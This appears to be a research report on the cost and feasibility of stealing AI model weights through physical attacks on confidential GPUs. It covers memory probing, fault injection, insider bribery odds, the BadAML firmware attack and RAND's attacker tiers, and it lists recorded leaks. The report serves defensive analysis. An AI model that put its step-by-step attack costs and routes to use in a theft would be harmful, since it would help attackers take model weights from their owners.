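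Machines that use gallium ions can work on features down to about seven nanometres. Helium machines reach one or two nanometres but cost three to five times as much to rent, or up to $1,750 an hour. Electron microscopes, which produce images without cutting, usually cost less to rent. The rental price is therefore a weak barrier, although a thief would need an operator who asks no questions. Skilled people and ruined GPUs cost more than the instruments.

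The best-known recent precedent is an attack on the Raspberry Pi RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar. Researchers used a focused ion beam to read its antifuse memory, which permanently stores each programmed bit as a tiny, deliberate short circuit. Manufacturers had regarded antifuses as a safe place for keys.

We can infer little about HBM from this result. The RP2350 retains its stored secrets when it is off, so the researchers could take their time, and its antifuse memory holds only eight kilobytes. An H100 has ten million times as much HBM, which loses its data without power. The H100's chip also has much finer features than the RP2350's, which is made on a 40-nanometre process.

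Another researcher attacked the RP2350 with a home-made laser system. He ground away part of the package and fired a brief pulse at the back of the chip. The pulse made the chip malfunction at the right moment, which let him bypass its protections. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) classes such attacks as semi-invasive, because the attacker opens the package but doesn't touch the wiring.

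This precedent may carry over better. If a well-timed fault made a GPU accept unsigned firmware, that firmware might be able to read the HBM through the GPU's own circuits, without anyone tapping 5,120 wires. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers glitching a chip's voltage just as it checks a firmware signature. They also describe common defences, such as repeating important steps and comparing the results. How well NVIDIA's GPUs resist such faults isn't public, and this is probably the largest gap in any estimate of what the package protects.

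### What smartcard certification can add

Smartcard makers have dealt with invasive attacks for decades, and evaluators score these attacks in a standard way. Under ENISA's guidance, they award points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and design knowledge it requires, and the samples and equipment it uses. A high total means that only a very capable attacker should succeed, but the points don't convert into dollars.

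ENISA's separate scores for developing an attack and repeating it suit GPUs well, since most of the work of opening an H100 would go into learning how. Its scoring of samples suits them poorly, because thirty ruined H100s cost $900,000 and thirty ruined smartcards cost almost nothing. Smartcards are also easier to attack in that they keep their secret in permanent memory, but their makers usually add shields and sensors that react to tampering. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no such sensors in NVIDIA's GPUs.

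Even hardware with such sensors may not stop a state. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale in early 2025 had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Since this is true even of products built to resist tampering, any cost estimate for a GPU should have wide error bars.

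### Keys and electromagnetic leaks

The RP2350 result is more relevant to the secret that NVIDIA burns into every GPU, which the GPU uses to prove its identity. The secret survives without power, so a thief could buy a GPU and work on it without time pressure. If the same method worked on NVIDIA's fuses, the marginal cost would be one $30,000 GPU and a few days of laboratory time. The thief could then sign false attestation reports that appear to come from that GPU.

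At present such a key would add little, because the DDR5 attackers got past the GPU check by borrowing a genuine report. The key would become more valuable if NVIDIA tied each report to a particular virtual machine. A model owner can limit the damage by keeping a list of approved GPUs as well as approved processors.

A chip also gives off electromagnetic signals that depend on the data it handles, and an attacker can record these without opening anything. Wang and Oswald expect GPUs to leak more than CPUs because they use more power and move more data. Ganji (2025) argues in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* that such leaks, or faults induced with a laser, could reveal a model's weights, but gives no measurements.

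The main difficulty is the size of the model. An attacker who recovered a thousand weights a second would need 32 years to recover a trillion. Electromagnetic leaks are a more plausible threat to a short secret, such as a key, than to the weights.

### Eight packages for one model

An attacker who reads the HBM directly also has to deal with the way operators split a large model. Suppose the model is spread over eight GPUs and each attempt to read a package succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. With one attempt per package, the chance of a full set is

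p^8

Even at p = 50 per cent for each package, the thief gets all eight slices only about once in 256 tries.

The thief can also look for missing slices in other copies of the model, if the operator splits them all the same way. With up to m tries at each slice, the chance of a full set becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^m)^8

With no limit on retries, the thief will use 8/p packages on average. The last column prices them at $30,000 each.

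| Success per package | Full set, no retries | Full set, up to five tries per slice | Average packages with unlimited retries | Cost of those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 0.08% | 80 | $2.4 million |
| 30% | 0.007% | 23% | 27 | $800,000 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 78% | 16 | $480,000 |
| 80% | 17% | 99.7% | 10 | $300,000 |
| 90% | 43% | Over 99.9% | 9 | $270,000 |

Splitting the model is thus a strong defence against an attacker who gets one chance at one server. It is weak if the attacker has access to many copies and can keep trying, because it then adds at most a few million dollars to the cost of the attack, even when nine in ten attempts fail.

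Detection makes a bigger difference. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the model's owner, the chance of at least one alert is 56 per cent over 16 attempts and 98 per cent over 80. A technician would struggle to replace 80 GPUs unnoticed, but a cloud operator could record the replacements as ordinary hardware failures, and could avoid most alerts by discarding broken packages before they go into service.

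As with interposers, if a method doesn't suit the hardware, it would fail on every copy, and the formula would make the theft look easier than it is.

The assumption that a thief needs all eight slices may also be too strict. A thief with seven might be able to retrain the missing part with extra computing, so an owner shouldn't assume that an incomplete copy is worthless. If seven were enough, the chance of success without retries would rise from 0.4 to 3.5 per cent at p = 50 per cent, and from 43 to 81 per cent at p = 90 per cent.

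An owner could also divide the model differently in each copy, so that slices from different servers overlapped or left gaps. The thief would then need more packages, though overlapping slices might still cover the whole model.

### A rough price for the whole attack

This rough budget uses the GPU price and hourly rate given above. The other numbers are invented, including the assumed 30 per cent success rate for the theft.

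| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Ten for two years, at $300,000 a year each | $6,000,000 |
| Machine time for development | 2,000 hours at $350 | $700,000 |
| GPUs for practice | 30 at $30,000 | $900,000 |
| GPUs for the theft | 27 at $30,000 | $810,000 |
| Machine time for the theft | 20 hours per GPU at $350 | $189,000 |
| Total | | About $8.6 million |

About $7.6 million of this is fixed development cost, so a second theft from the same type of GPU would cost $1 million. The total excludes bribes, access to the building and the penalty for getting caught.

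The real figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. A fault attack on the firmware might need a small team and a few GPUs, while tapping the memory wires might need instruments that don't exist yet. The attack may also be impossible on current packages at any price. But if $8.6 million is roughly right, an attack on weights worth $100 million would break even at a success rate of about 9 per cent. For weights worth $1 billion, that falls to less than 1 per cent.

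This is much more than the memory-module attacks cost, and most criminals could not afford it. Someone who expects to gain billions from the weights would worry more about whether the attack works than about its price.

### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

The attack would be much less useful if the HBM held ciphertext. Sources disagree about whether it does in Blackwell. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink, but Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that HBM is unencrypted in both Hopper and Blackwell.

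Jain and colleagues are almost certainly right. Chrapek and colleagues gave no source for their statement and tested only an H100, because no cloud company yet offered a B100 in confidential mode. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI services, also describes the HBM as unencrypted, and lists only CPU memory, PCIe traffic and, from Blackwell on, NVLink traffic as encrypted.

NVIDIA's own documents also suggest that Blackwell's HBM is unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur list NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell but not HBM encryption, which would be a major selling point. They do mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this is probably loose wording, since nearly the same phrase appears in NVIDIA's 2023 paper on the H100, whose HBM everyone agrees is unencrypted. NVIDIA attributes Blackwell's slowdown in confidential mode to the submission of work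 to the GPU and transfers from the CPU, and doesn't mention memory encryption.

Loose wording is common on this subject and may have caused the confusion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* opens by describing weights as encrypted "in GPU memory", but its detailed list of encrypted paths covers only PCIe, the command channel and NVLink. With well-tuned software, confidential mode slowed a single B200 by less than 1 per cent. This is consistent with the list but doesn't prove that the memory is unencrypted, because fast dedicated hardware could encrypt it with little slowdown.

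It is harder to tell whether Rubin, the next generation, encrypts the wires to the HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a rack of Rubin GPUs, with NVLink and the link to the CPU running almost as fast as they would without encryption. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes encryption of data as it travels between GPUs and CPUs. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) claims that Rubin "encrypts every bus". Taken literally, that would include the wires to the HBM, but the article names only the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink fabric.

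| Generation | PCIe | NVLink | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | Almost certainly unencrypted |
| Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted | No clear claim of encryption |

A model owner choosing hardware should ask NVIDIA about Rubin's HBM and get the answer in writing. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, 2025) listed protecting device memory among the problems that still needed work from security experts.

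### What encryption would cost

Jain and colleagues call the overhead of encrypting HBM "prohibitive" but give no figure. Petrie and Aarne do. They assume that an H100 moves 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its HBM, that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations, and that the GPU can perform 1.98 million billion operations a second. The share of the GPU's capacity that encryption would use is then

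(3 × 10^12 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11 per cent

They also treat this as the share of power, and describe the calculation as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Encryption without authentication would take about 50 operations per byte, which would lower the result to 7.6 per cent. It would still hide the weights from a probe, but it wouldn't detect someone altering the memory.

The estimate should hold reasonably well for newer GPUs. VentureBeat lists HBM bandwidth of about 8 terabytes a second for Blackwell and 22 for Rubin, an increase by a factor of 2.75. Low-precision computing speed increases by a factor of 2.5, so the share of computing capacity needed for encryption would grow by about a tenth.

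Dedicated circuits could encrypt the data for less than Petrie and Aarne estimate, since they assume that encryption uses the GPU's general computing capacity. Blackwell already has such circuits for NVLink, and they work at or near full speed, according to a reply to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum. Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU. If Rubin encrypts all of that at close to full speed, it handles more encrypted traffic than an H100's entire HBM bandwidth.

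Dedicated circuits still reduce performance, though. The Blackwell benchmark found that confidential mode slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent, all of it due to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Server CPUs do encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran language models on Intel processors and found that throughput fell by about 5 to 11 per cent, partly because the models ran in a virtual machine. CPU memory is much slower than HBM, so the figures don't apply directly to GPUs, but they suggest that "prohibitive" is too strong.

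Whether 11 per cent is expensive depends on how widely the owner applies it. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, it comes to about $1,400 to $2,900 per GPU each year. For a thousand copies of a model on 32 GPUs each, that is $46 million to $92 million a year, which is small compared with weights worth billions. But 11 per cent of everything Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 would be nearly $1 billion in six months.

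The cost of encryption is better compared with the loss it would prevent. In the earlier invented case, a theft costs the owner $200 million and third parties $2 billion. Spending $46 million to $92 million a year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 2 to 4 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from blocking an attack that nobody has demonstrated. If dedicated circuits cut the overhead to 2 per cent, the required reduction would fall to 0.4 to 0.8 points. In either case, an owner who counted only its own loss would need a reduction eleven times as large.

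Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally accept security hardware that adds 1 or 2 per cent to their costs, or 5 per cent if regulators required it. They think 20 per cent would be acceptable only with strong support from senior leaders. By that measure, an ordinary commercial customer would accept 2 per cent but not 11 per cent. NVIDIA could also make HBM encryption optional, so that only owners of valuable models would have slower GPUs and use more power, although every buyer would pay for the extra circuits.

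Even with encrypted HBM, the keys and working data would still be inside the GPU chip, where the wires are much finer than those leading to the memory. An attacker would have to probe the chip itself or make its firmware misbehave. Encrypting the HBM would not stop an attacker from forging a CPU attestation, so an owner should address that attack first.

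## Recorded thefts and access to the machines

No one is publicly known to have stolen model weights through a physical attack on a server. The two best-known leaks of weights came from people who had permission to download them. Other recent cases at AI companies involved employees or weaknesses in ordinary business software.

### Leaks and thefts at AI companies

Meta released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but they had already spread through file-sharing networks. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version.

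In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral lost little because miqu was a compressed copy of an older model. Mensch asked the uploader for attribution instead of demanding its removal.

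Confidential computing might have prevented the Mistral leak. If the customer had received only encrypted weights, which its server could decrypt inside a TEE, the employee could not have simply copied the file. An employee with access to the server room could still have fitted an interposer.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents instead of weights. According to the indictment, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which got them past Google's leak-detection systems. The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages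 about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. The department's list of the trade secrets doesn't include weights, and his method would be impractical for copying a terabyte of them.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the seven theft counts but threw out the seven espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. The judge described the theft in the ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but Google's systems had failed to stop it for a year.

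*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of a day short of a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network. The law allows up to ten years per count, and a judge would probably punish the theft of a frontier model more severely. But if penalties stay near this level, they will add little to the cost side of the break-even condition when the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

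In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. OpenAI found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes the recorder as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99.

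This is the only case here in which someone allegedly planted hardware. The parts cost even less than KU Leuven's interposer, but OpenAI found the device within days. The company then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed the engineer looking behind the television. An attacker who has to return for an interposer left in a server runs a similar risk, although people are less likely to find a small board inside a server than a device in a meeting room.

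Also in October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described an intrusion at Anthropic through third-party software. The intruders were researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting, gives more detail. Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal chats about advanced models, but no model weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral tried for several days to break into the company's own software and failed before turning to the third-party tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

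Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Either way, the intruders would have needed several more steps to reach the weights. But the salary and job-offer details in the records could help a thief identify employees worth bribing.

| Case | Route | What got out | Outcome |
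|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2023 | Approved download, then publication | Weights | Permanent leak |
| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Permanent leak |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Employee with legitimate access | Over 2,000 pages of trade secrets | Prison sentence, under appeal |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Employee with a recorder (alleged) | Not known | Employee dismissed and charged |
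| Anthropic, 2026 | Third-party business software | Internal business data | Anthropic closed the route |

### What the record leaves out

These cases support the view that physical attack is rarely the easiest route. Most of the people involved already had legitimate access or could get what they wanted through software, so an interposer would only have added work and risk.

The recorded thefts are weaker evidence about the future, because until recently thieves had little reason to attack confidential GPUs physically. Companies run most models without confidential mode, according to Jain and colleagues, and the DDR5 attack became public only in October 2025. Past thefts will become a poorer guide as AI companies close off easier ways to steal weights.

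The record is also biased towards thefts that somebody made public. We know about the Llama and Mistral leaks because the leakers published the weights, and about Ding because prosecutors charged him. A thief who copied weights and used them privately might leave no public trace.

Suppose that each physical theft has a chance d of becoming public, independently of the others. If there have been n thefts, the chance that none is public is

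(1 − d)^n

If there had been five thefts, each with a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be public is 3 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, it is 59 per cent. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against a wave of clumsy physical thefts by criminals, but little evidence about whether a state has carried out a few careful ones.

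States have attacked hardware before, and some operations remained secret for years. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet listening devices in 16 electric typewriters from American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. The devices recorded keystrokes and transmitted them by radio, and the earliest had been in use for about eight years. According to an NSA history, the Soviets probably gained access to the typewriters during shipping. By comparison, NVIDIA's first confidential GPU, the H100, has been on sale for only about four years.

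The NSA has similarly tampered with network equipment on its way to targets. In an internal newsletter from 2010, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted the equipment, took it to a secret location, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. The newsletter's headline described the targets as "some of SIGINT's hardest" (SIGINT is signals intelligence). Another leaked NSA document, a catalogue of spying equipment, listed 50 USB plugs with hidden radios at about $1 million, or roughly $20,000 each. That is much more than academics spent on their interposers, but a tiny fraction of the value of frontier weights.

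These operations show that states are willing to tamper with equipment in transit when a target is otherwise hard to reach. They targeted communications, not AI models, and don't establish that any state has attacked a GPU server. Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese agents had put spy chips on Supermicro server boards deserves less weight because it is unconfirmed. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

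### The price of getting to the machine

The parts for an interposer cost less than $1,000, so for most attackers the main obstacle to a physical attack is getting access to the machines. The difficulty of getting access varies more between attackers than the price of equipment does.

| Attacker | Access they already have | What they still have to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider at a guarded site | None | Insiders willing to help |
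| Data-centre technician | The room and open servers | Control of the host's software, and a buyer |
| Repair or disposal contractor | Servers and parts outside the building | A way to use them against a running service |
| Operator | Servers, building and host software | The silence of its own staff |

An outsider mainly has to recruit people. Suppose that one technician in ten would accept a bribe, and that half of those who refuse would report the offer. Each approach then has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 45 per cent chance of exposure. If the outsider keeps asking until one or the other happens, the chance of finding a willing technician before anyone reports the offer is

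0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) ≈ 18 per cent

TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system, so the outsider may need an administrator as well. If administrators respond the same way, the chance of recruiting both falls to about 3 per cent. On these invented figures, the size of the bribe seems to be a small part of the problem. Doubling it from $500,000 to $1 million would hardly matter to a buyer who values the weights at $1 billion, but exposure could end the operation. A state can reduce this risk by placing its own person in a job and waiting, which takes more time than money.

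A technician is already past the guards and can fit an interposer during ordinary maintenance. The obstacle is that technicians usually handle only the hardware, while administrators control the software. An operator can make access harder without changing the chip by strictly separating the two jobs and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server. These rules work only if staff follow them. Ding allegedly had a colleague scan Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, which made Ding appear to be working there while in China.

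Contractors get servers and parts without entering the data centre. A discarded GPU contains no weights, and the drives should contain only ciphertext. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google also physically destroys old storage media. The CPU may be more useful. If it is still on the model owner's approved list, a disposal contractor could put it in another server, extract its attestation key and impersonate the old machine. Operators should therefore remove a processor from the list before it leaves the site, even for repair.

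The operator already has access to the machines at no cost, and it can schedule the necessary outage as maintenance. It might not need an interposer. At start-up, the host gives a virtual machine tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious host inserts a program that reads the virtual machine's private memory from inside, after the processor has decrypted it. According to one article, Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, reproduced the attack on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP. Including the tables in the attestation report defends against the attack by letting a customer detect a change. Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for the tables, according to the same article.

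An operator that can use such a software flaw has little reason to risk an interposer, which technicians might find. The physical attack becomes more attractive once chipmakers and cloud providers fix these flaws, because the weakness in memory encryption remains for the life of the processor.

### Guards as a substitute for stronger chips

The industry replies that guarded sites provide the physical protection the chip lacks. This is persuasive for the largest clouds, where an outsider can probably find a better way to steal the weights than attacking the GPUs physically.

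This argument is less persuasive when the operator is the attacker, since the guards work for the operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, defending the arrangement on different grounds. Glaze calls removing the host from the set of trusted parties a bad threat model, because no security layer has ever been impenetrable. Glaze argues that the technology is meant to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and that a cloud company won't steal from customers because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

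This argument is also economic, but it depends on what the operator could lose rather than on the cost of an attack. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to a cloud company and being caught stealing them would cost it $50 billion. The theft becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 2 per cent, and a conspiracy of several employees would easily reach that level. The same reasoning provides little assurance about a hosting company worth $20 million, because a state that wanted access to its servers could buy the whole company for much less than the weights are worth.

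Frontier developers mostly use large clouds, so this weakness affects them less than it affects smaller model owners. It matters more when they put weights on a customer's premises, as Google offers to do with Gemini. The customer isn't in the hosting business, so it has no reputation as a host to protect.

Governments can also demand help from an operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns about national security letters, which are US government demands for records that can include a gag order. The government issued over 11,000 in 2023. The article overstates what these letters can do, since US law limits them to records such as subscriber and billing details. Obtaining a customer's memory contents or a chipmaker's keys would require a stronger legal order. The underlying concern is still valid, because an operator under a secret order could cooperate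 without the reputational loss that Glaze relies on, and the government would need mostly paperwork to gain access.

### Proving where a machine is

Guards help a remote customer only if the customer knows that the machine is in the guarded building, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run the same file on a suitable Intel server at home. The resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign anything that ties the processor to its building.

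*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* proposes a version of the approved list in which the cloud company publishes the identifiers of its processors and customers check attestation reports against them. The company could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a processor is on the list without revealing which one it is. If the company moves a virtual machine to another server, the customer has to check again.

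The proposal does not claim to reduce the need to trust the cloud company, which must still keep attackers away from the processors and remove stolen or discarded ones from its list.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in a similar way, except that the operator signs a statement for each processor. Resetting a processor to its factory state changes its identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. An operator can do this to recover after someone extracts a key, and it is also a sensible step before disposing of a server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel had published the specification but had not yet released the tools for using it. Google was reportedly working on its own link between processors and its cloud.

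Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already provide signed evidence of who hosts a virtual machine. Amazon's version, Nitro, is the simplest to check, with one document and one chain of signatures. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so a customer who has verified that Amazon hosts the machine is still exposed to Amazon employees with physical access.

Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies and blockchain networks, has human witnesses verify that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control, instead of relying on the operator's word. This helps when an operator can't or won't sign an endorsement, but witnesses have to check every processor, which would be slow for a service with thousands of servers. Their checks also show only who controlled the processor on the day of the visit. The project plans continuous monitoring, which would address this, but hasn't deployed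 it.

Another approach is to measure how quickly a machine responds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. This could confirm a GPU's country but not its building. A thief could also put an ordinary computer near the trusted server and have it answer with a stolen attestation key.

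These methods all help against an attacker who takes a genuine processor somewhere else, but none would detect a technician who fits an interposer to an approved server inside the approved building. For that, an operator needs outside inspectors and sensors that detect when someone opens a server. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an example of a service that combines a certified site with intrusion detection.

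### A building designed around the weights

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes making the whole building part of the defence. It describes sites designed to meet Security Level 5, RAND's highest level of protection, which should withstand the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods, mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified, to check the most important components and the communication between the parts. They would leave out every feature that the site doesn't need.

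Limited connectivity makes it harder to move stolen weights out over the network. Suppose a site produces 1,000 answers at once, each at 100 bytes a second, and its outgoing link can carry no more than that. An attacker who took over the entire link would need about 116 days to send a terabyte, and no user would receive an answer during that time. A thief inside could still carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, so the design also restricts physical access.

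RAND says operators could build such sites now with proven technology, and recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A secure site gives limited protection to a commercial model if the company also runs the same weights in a hundred ordinary data centres, because a thief will choose one of those. RAND's design is most useful for models that a company keeps entirely inside secure sites, including unreleased models, which are also the most valuable to a thief. Even there, someone has to install and repair the machines. The design can reduce how many people do this and what each can reach, but whoever runs the site still has to decide whom to let in.

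## Attacker budgets compared with attack costs

The parts for a bus attack cost less than $1,000, while an attack on the GPU package might cost around $8.6 million. Whether either cost deters an attacker depends on the attacker's budget. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) estimates budgets for five tiers of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

### Five tiers of attacker

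RAND calls the tiers operational capacity (OC) categories:

| Tier | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure (insiders have access instead) |
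| OC4 | Standard operations by states | 100, in various professions | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, intercepted communications and other state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each budget is the most an attacker can spend on one operation, not counting the resources it already has. The tiers therefore describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC5 operation against one target and OC4 operations against many others.

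Nevo and colleagues think the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost up to $1 billion. The United States can easily afford that, since its Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An OC5 operation that cost $1 billion over four years would take $250 million a year, which is about 7 per cent of that budget and roughly a third to two-thirds of North Korea's, reportedly $400 million to $800 million a year. Very few states can pay for several such operations at once.

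Budgets rise unevenly between tiers. An OC5 operation has 100 times the budget of an OC4 operation, so an attack that costs $50 million is five times an OC4 budget but only 5 per cent of an OC5 budget.

RAND matches each tier with a security level (SL). For example, a system at SL3 should stop most OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 should stop most OC4 operations. The standard for SL5 is weaker and requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system stops most OC5 operations.

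The physical requirements become much stricter at the higher levels:

- At SL2, guards admit only authorised people to the data centre.
- At SL3, staff also search the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices.
- At SL4, the company uses confidential computing, bans phones and laptops near the servers, and makes sure that no one or two people can reach the servers without further approval.
- At SL5, nobody works on the system alone. The weights stay in an isolated network or in special devices with tamper-proof enclosures, and staff frequently inspect the isolated machines for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorised devices.

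RAND never relies on confidential computing alone. SL4 combines it with strict guarding, and the special devices at SL5 have a TEE inside a physical enclosure that an ordinary GPU lacks. A company that turns on confidential mode in an ordinary data centre is therefore well short of SL4. A technician who can open a server unsupervised could defeat confidential mode with an interposer.

### Where the estimates come from

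RAND developed the tiers and levels with the help of 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts also estimated how likely each tier was to succeed with each of the 38 kinds of attack, by commenting on draft scores and then discussing them in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, so some scores may reflect just a few people's views.

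The published scores are rough averages, which RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. The estimates are therefore least certain for physical attacks by states, the attacks that matter most for confidential GPUs.

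They disagreed just as widely about defences. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In their 2026 follow-up on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five tiers with the same staffing, times and budgets. They consulted 20 experts, who again disagreed about physical security. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, but most from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. The intelligence experts probably know more about what states do, although they may be used to budgets that no company would accept.

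### How likely physical attacks are to succeed

The experts scored each attack from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20–40 per cent, 3 means 40–60 per cent, 4 means 60–80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are the scores for the seven kinds of physical access, with two ways of recruiting insiders for comparison:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
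|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Leaving malicious portable devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other places, such as homes and hotels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting past electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating the physical security of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
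| Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizing the site with troops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Of the attacks Nevo and colleagues consider, defeating the physical security of hardware is the closest match to an attack on a confidential GPU. It includes chilling memory, opening chips, disturbing their clocks or voltage, and firing lasers at transistors. They give even an OC5 operation only a 40–60 per cent chance of success, and suspect that only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the necessary skills.

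An attack counts as successful in these scores if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, so the scores don't give the chance of stealing a model. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic security (SL1), plus any defence the attack is meant to defeat. They also considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk, and they scored the most capable attacker in each tier.

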